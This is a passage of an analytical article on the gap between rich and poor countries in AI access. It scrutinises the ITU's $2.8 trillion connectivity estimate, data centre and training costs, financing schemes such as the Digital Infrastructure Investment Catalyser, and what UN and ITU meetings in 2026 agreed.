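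Raschka's comparison covers only closed models that the public can use, and companies don't have to release their best ones. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model, which is very good at finding security flaws in software, to selected organisations. The United Nations panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, open-weight models might seem to be catching up with the best AI while falling further behind it.

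Cheap phones and falling prices wouldn't give countries access to an AI model that isn't for sale. A company might use such a model to design drugs or write software, and sell only the results. Patients in Malawi could still benefit from a new malaria drug, but the profits and the best-paid work would stay with the company. Danish hospitals and firms couldn't use the model either, so Denmark would be in much the same position as Malawi. Inequality between countries might then grow a great deal, with one or two countries pulling ahead of the rest, including most rich ones.

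## What closing the gap would cost, and what is being tried

Lamanauskas said that bridging the digital infrastructure gap would take $2.8 trillion of investment by 2030. That figure is the upper end of an ITU estimate for the whole world, and only about 60% of it is for infrastructure. The estimate includes some data centres, but the ITU didn't size them for AI. UN agencies, development banks and governments have proposed several ways to narrow the AI divide, but few of the proposals include much money or any obligations. The proposals also differ on whether poor countries should pay first for data centres or for electricity, schooling and cheap connections.

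### What the $2.8 trillion would buy

The ITU's *Connecting humanity action blueprint* (2025) puts the cost of "universal, meaningful" connectivity at $2.596 trillion to $2.846 trillion through 2030. The goal is for everyone aged 15 and over to use the internet, with a connection of at least 20 megabits a second that costs no more than 2% of income.

| Item | Cost in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Local networks (fibre, 4G and satellite) | 330–390 |
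| Long-distance fibre, and exchanges where networks swap traffic | 90–110 |
| Data centres | 180–220 |
| Running the new local networks for five years | 860–990 |
| Making internet service and phones affordable | 983 |
| Training in digital skills | 152 |
| Better regulation | 0.6 |

Infrastructure, including its running costs, comes to between $1.5 trillion and $1.7 trillion. The Grenada Chronicle reprint of the interview assigns the whole $2.8 trillion to digital infrastructure, so either Lamanauskas or the reporter used the wrong total. An earlier article, The Guardian Nigeria's *ITU tasks countries on $1.6tr digital infrastructure investments*, reports his figure for infrastructure as $1.6 trillion.

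To estimate the cost of the local networks, the ITU divided the world into squares one kilometre across and estimated which lack a fast enough connection. It assumed fibre for squares with at least 300 people, satellite for those with less than one, and wireless 4G for those in between. It started from American prices and adjusted the labour for local wages. Connecting an American home to fibre costs about $1,000, of which $700 is labour. Where builders earn a tenth as much, the labour costs $70 and the whole connection $370. The satellite prices are less reliable, because they come from two companies' figures for rural homes in the United States.

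The affordability figure is the estimated cost of subsidizing internet service. For each income group in each country, the ITU counted the part of the price that exceeds 2% of income. For a farmer who earns $40 a month, 2% is 80 cents. If a mobile plan costs $6 a month, the estimate includes the remaining $5.20, or $312 over five years.

This method has some odd results. North America accounts for $59 billion of the mobile subsidy, more than South Asia, probably because American operators mostly sell unlimited plans and the ITU priced a 10-gigabyte plan. Europe accounts for $40 billion of the $152 billion for training, because the estimate includes paying people to attend and European wages are high. Some money may also be counted twice. Phone companies pay their running costs out of customers' bills, so part of the $965 billion meant to help people pay for service would also cover the cost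 of running the new networks.

The standard is also much higher than most uses of AI require, since a chatbot, for example, works over a much slower connection. At most 250 million people are offline because they have no mobile signal, but the estimate includes the cost of new networks for 2.3 to 2.6 billion, mainly because it assumes towns need fibre.

### Data centres in the estimate

Data centres make up less than 8% of the total. The ITU estimated that poorer countries would need another 31.7 GW of capacity across all regions to match the upper-middle-income average of 24 watts per household. It assumed that each square foot of data centre costs $850 to build and uses 150 watts, or about $5.7 million per megawatt. Multiplying that cost by the capacity needed gives $180 billion, the bottom of the ITU's range.

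That price covers only construction, and filling the same buildings with AI processors would probably cost several times as much. The 24 watts is also an average for data centres of all kinds, so the estimate doesn't measure how much computing a country needs for AI.

Africa would need another 6.0 GW to reach even this modest target, almost fifteen times the 410 MW that Knight Frank found operating there in 2025. About a quarter of the world shortfall is in China. China is already an upper-middle-income country, so it is unclear why it needs help to reach that group's average.

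### The whole world or Africa?

In October 2025 UNCTAD reported Lamanauskas as saying that Africa would need $2.6 trillion by 2030 to close its infrastructure gap. That figure is the low end of the same worldwide estimate, so either he or the article's writer made a mistake.

The ITU doesn't publish a total for Africa, but its regional figures allow a rough estimate. Africa would need about $485 billion to make service and phones affordable, $91 billion to $101 billion to build local networks, and around $250 billion to run them, since running costs rise with building costs. Data centres and training add about $50 billion. Together these come to roughly $900 billion, a third of the world total. This leaves out long-distance fibre and exchanges, but adding the whole world's spending on those would bring Africa's total to only about $1 trillion.

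### The cost per person, and who might pay

Building the networks alone, without data centres or running costs, would cost about $190 for each person they newly cover. The full $2.8 trillion comes to about $1,270 for each of the 2.2 billion people Lamanauskas said were offline, or $255 a year for five years, which is more than half the income of a farmer who earns $480 a year. That total would also pay for faster connections, cheaper plans and training for people who are already online, so $1,270 is far more than the cost of connecting one more person.

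Spending would also continue after 2030. The ITU assumes that a tenth of the new network is ready after one year and all of it after five. If running costs rise in proportion, the finished network would cost around $330 billion to $380 billion a year to run.

Spread over five years, the full estimate comes to about $560 billion a year. Foreign direct investment in the digital economy averages $122 billion a year worldwide, according to eTrade for all, a partnership led by UNCTAD. Official aid from rich donor countries for all purposes was about $212 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. Even if donors spent all of it on connectivity, it would cover less than two-fifths of the annual cost.

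These comparisons make the task look harder than it is, because domestic phone companies build most networks and recover the money from customers. The ITU expects them to recover a large part of the infrastructure costs this way, but its estimate doesn't cover who should pay for the rest. The unrecovered costs come mostly from serving people who are too poor or too remote to be profitable.

Pledges are much smaller than the need. By May 2024, governments, companies and others had promised $50.96 billion through Partner2Connect, the ITU's pledge scheme, towards a goal of $100 billion by 2026 (ITU (2024)). Even the full $100 billion would be less than 4% of the $2.8 trillion needed, and some promised projects may never happen.

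The new estimate is more than six times the ITU's 2020 figure of $428 billion, although the acting head of Saudi Arabia's telecommunications regulator, which published the new estimate with the ITU, described it as nearly five times higher (ITU (2025)). Inflation explains some of the rise, but the ITU also doubled its target speed, aimed to cover everyone instead of 90% of people, and added data centres and almost $1 trillion in subsidies.

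### Attracting investors

UNCTAD and the ITU have founded the Digital Infrastructure Investment Catalyser, with World Bank support, to raise money from several sources, share data and strengthen skills (UNCTAD). UNCTAD's role is to identify the investments countries need. It scheduled a session called *Investment in AI Infrastructure* (2026) in Doha for the day after Lamanauskas's interview, to advance the scheme.

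The reasoning is that some useful networks are almost profitable enough to build. Suppose a rural network costs $100 million and earns 7% a year, but private investors want 12%. If a development bank lends half the money at 2%, the network can pay the bank $1 million a year and the private investors $6 million, a 12% return on their half. The bank's $50 million has then brought in $50 million from private investors.

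The founders don't appear to have announced how much money the Catalyser has raised, or any network it has financed. The Catalyser also can't do much for places where a network would lose money every year, such as villages where few people can afford service. Those places need a lasting subsidy, because even a cheap loan has to be repaid. Foreign investors already prefer larger markets, and ten economies receive 80% of the new digital projects in the Global South. A scheme that makes investment easier could speed up projects in Indonesia but change little in Malawi.

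### Sharing computers

UNCTAD has proposed a shared computing facility, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to spread a cost that few poor countries can bear alone. CERN's members pay roughly in proportion to national income, so a country like Malawi would pay little under the same rule. In *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, published in October 2026, World Bank economists also recommend that countries in Sub-Saharan Africa, where only 5% of data centres are ready for AI, split the fixed costs of digital infrastructure.

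The ITU suggests that several countries could share one large regional data centre, with each keeping its sensitive government records in its own small prefabricated data centre of 1 to 5 MW. This would suit countries that want control over a few vital services but don't have enough demand to fill a large data centre.

CERN is an imperfect model, though, because every country can use its discoveries, while an hour on a processor can go to only one user. The members of a shared AI facility would have to decide how to divide its computing time. The European countries that jointly own LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, get time on it according to how much they paid. If an African facility did the same, its poorest members would get the least. If it gave every member an equal share, Nigeria might see little reason to pay more than Togo.

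UNCTAD's facility is still a proposal. Its supporters would need to find a host country, a budget and a reliable power supply before it could run any models.

### Small AI, and the conditions for using it

The World Bank thinks most developing countries will gain more by adapting existing AI than by building the most advanced models. It uses the term "small AI" for affordable tools that do one kind of task and suit local languages and needs. They can work with little bandwidth or computing power. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes 1.5 gigabytes, which fits on many phones.

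Nuru, a free phone app developed by Pennsylvania State University and agricultural organisations, diagnoses cassava diseases from a photograph of a leaf and needs no internet connection. Mrisho and colleagues tested it in East Africa and reported in 2020 that it identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40% to 58% for agricultural advisers and 18% to 31% for farmers. These figures do not show whether the app improves harvests, and a farmer who knows that her cassava is infected still needs healthy cuttings to replant.

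Small tools also go out of date. A team might spend two years collecting photographs and training a model, then find that a cheap general model does the job better. The photographs would still be useful for testing or improving the new model, so local data may be a better investment for many ministries than a model of their own. Small AI could help many people, but it seems unlikely to narrow the income gap much if the largest gains go to companies that run thousands of AI agents.

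The World Bank argues that technology is "no longer the biggest bottleneck". It lists what countries need in order to use AI well:

- reliable electricity
- internet connections
- well-organised data
- digital skills
- effective management
- capable institutions

About 43% of formal firms in the United States report using AI, compared with about 23% in India, and the gap is wider for advanced uses. The World Bank blames unreliable electricity, slow broadband and low adult literacy in South Asia.

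These conditions fit the trials in Kenyan clinics and Sierra Leonean schools, where AI came with records, managers or technical help. A country that met all of them, though, would probably not be poor. The list explains why AI may help rich countries more, but it does little to show where a finance minister with $50 million should start. Fixing the electricity supply could take decades, whereas a ministry might put its farm or clinic records in order within a year or two.

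In October 2026 the World Bank Group also launched what it calls its first digital strategy, which combines its lending to governments with its investment in private companies (O'Grady, in *World Bank Group launches digital strategy for developing nations*). The Bank can spend far more on this than the ITU, whose budget is around $200 million a year. But it provides most of its money as loans, which governments must repay whether or not the technology works.

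### Training

The ITU estimates that 1.2 billion people need training in basic digital skills and another 311 million in more advanced ones. It puts the average cost at about $74 a person for the basic course and about $205 for the advanced one. Most of this is pay to replace the week's wages people would otherwise lose by attending. Without that pay, a market trader who earns $3 a day may not be able to attend even a free course.

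Mobile operators also favour training. *The $3,5-trillion opportunity in closing the digital literacy gap* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 38% of the world's people are offline despite having mobile broadband coverage, according to GSMA Intelligence, part of the operators' trade association. The ITU's figures imply 21%. The most likely reason for the difference is that GSMA counts people as offline if they don't use the internet on a phone, even if they use it in other ways. Both figures suggest that many people need something other than a new mast, though operators would gain customers if governments paid for the training.

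Ghana's trade minister told an UNCTAD conference in 2025 that the country's One Million Coders initiative would help turn fear of losing jobs to AI into opportunity. The plan is ambitious, since a million people is about 3% of Ghana's population. But AI agents can now do much of the simple programming that new coders usually start with. Teaching nurses, clerks and shopkeepers to use AI and check its answers may be safer, because they can apply those skills in the jobs they already have.

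Digital skills courses are better judged by their results than by the number of certificates they award. The ITU points out that many people learn digital skills by using the internet at home, at work or at school. Some people who take a course would therefore have learned anyway, and others will forget what they learned if they can't afford to go online afterwards. Women may benefit most from organised courses, because in some places the men of a household get online first.

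### What governments have agreed

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had created it the year before, together with the scientific panel on AI, as a place for governments and others to exchange views. Its co-chairs write a summary of the discussion but don't negotiate a treaty. The Dialogue took place in a week of events that drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Taking part has some value for countries that had no part in earlier talks on AI, but the Dialogue has no fund to distribute, so it can't buy them computers.

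Two months before the Doha conference, ITU members met in Nassau and adopted five Opinions on subjects including the digital divide. The Opinions are also non-binding (IT-Online (2026)).

The conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026 after three weeks, had more authority because it sets the ITU's work for the next four years. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that governments agreed the ITU should support international AI standards and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. They also want it to work on affordable connections, both for people without coverage and for those who have coverage but don't use it.

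Technical standards could help poorer countries modestly. If standards let a health ministry move its records and software from one AI supplier to another, for example, the ministry can bargain over the price. But companies can usually choose whether to follow the ITU's standards, and richer countries can send more engineers to the meetings where they are written.

The conference doesn't seem to have raised a large sum for the countries that need it. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed its Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. They can include treaty changes that bind governments. The ITU has restricted access to the provisional text, so it may contain commitments that the closing announcement left out. But the announced priorities on AI and affordable access mostly direct the ITU's own work and don't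 appear to oblige any government to build a network or give another country money.

Before the conference, governments had also disagreed about how large a role the ITU should have in running the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, opposed giving the ITU powers over internet addresses and architecture, which other bodies already manage. The ITU's role in extending access is much less controversial. In its negotiating position, the EU accepts that role but insists that governments share control of the internet with companies, engineers and civil society (Council of the EU, *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, 2026).

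Lamanauskas noted that 104 countries now have AI strategies, up from four a decade ago. These strategies commit governments to little unless they come with budgets.

### What to pay for first

The argument for building data centres first is that they take years to build and that countries without them will depend on foreign companies. A data centre can also make a power station easier to finance, because lenders are more willing to fund one if a large customer promises to buy part of its output for fifteen years. The station can sell the rest to homes and factories.

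Others would start with electricity, schooling and cheap internet connections. About 600 million people in Sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and the World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million by 2030. Unlike a data centre that sits unused while its processors age, these investments would still be useful if AI turned out to matter less than people expect. Children who learn to read, for example, benefit even if they never use a chatbot.

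The ITU's average costs give a rough idea of the choice.

| Use of the money | What $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|
| Data centre buildings | About 176 MW, without AI processors |
| Long-distance fibre | About 18,000 km |
| Satellite connections | 170,000 to 260,000 households |
| Basic digital training | About 13.6 million people |
| Smartphone subsidies | About an eighth of what Africa needs |

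Making a basic $30 smartphone affordable to everyone would cost about $18 billion, less than 1% of the $2.8 trillion. A phone is little use without affordable data, which costs far more to subsidise. Even so, the phones look like good value compared with data centres. Governments could start by cutting taxes on phones, as Colombia has done for cheaper models.

Evidence on AI use also supports starting with the basics. Countries with little computing power of their own can still use AI heavily, so the price of a connection probably holds back more people than a lack of data centres does. Vital services such as health records may still justify a small data centre from the start.

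Data centres compete less with schools and power lines when the money comes from different sources. A pension fund that might finance a data centre in Nairobi wouldn't otherwise build primary schools. The ITU notes that private companies are already keen to build data centres, so a government could let them pay for the construction and spend its tax revenue on schools and power lines. Data centres do compete for public money when companies ask for tax breaks or cheap electricity. If a government sells power to a 100 MW data centre at 3 cents a kilowatt-hour below cost, it loses about $26 million a year at full load.

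Nearly everyone in this argument has something to gain. Lamanauskas works for the ITU, which promotes connectivity and whose members include companies that sell network equipment. Microsoft, the source of his adoption figures, sells AI and cloud services, as do other companies that encourage governments to use more of both. Obinna Isiadinso, who says that Africa now has a "compute gap", leads investment in data centres for the IFC. The World Bank lends money for the foundations it recommends. Ministers can gain too, because opening a data centre attracts more publicity than repairing a rural power line.

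Such interests justify checking the claims but not dismissing them. In its own estimate, the ITU proposes new networks, a $20 smartphone, a worldwide training campaign and investment in African energy, even though electricity is outside its usual work. It also says that universal connectivity doesn't require a data centre in every country. That advice suits an agency that wants money for connections, but it is also consistent with the evidence on where people use AI.
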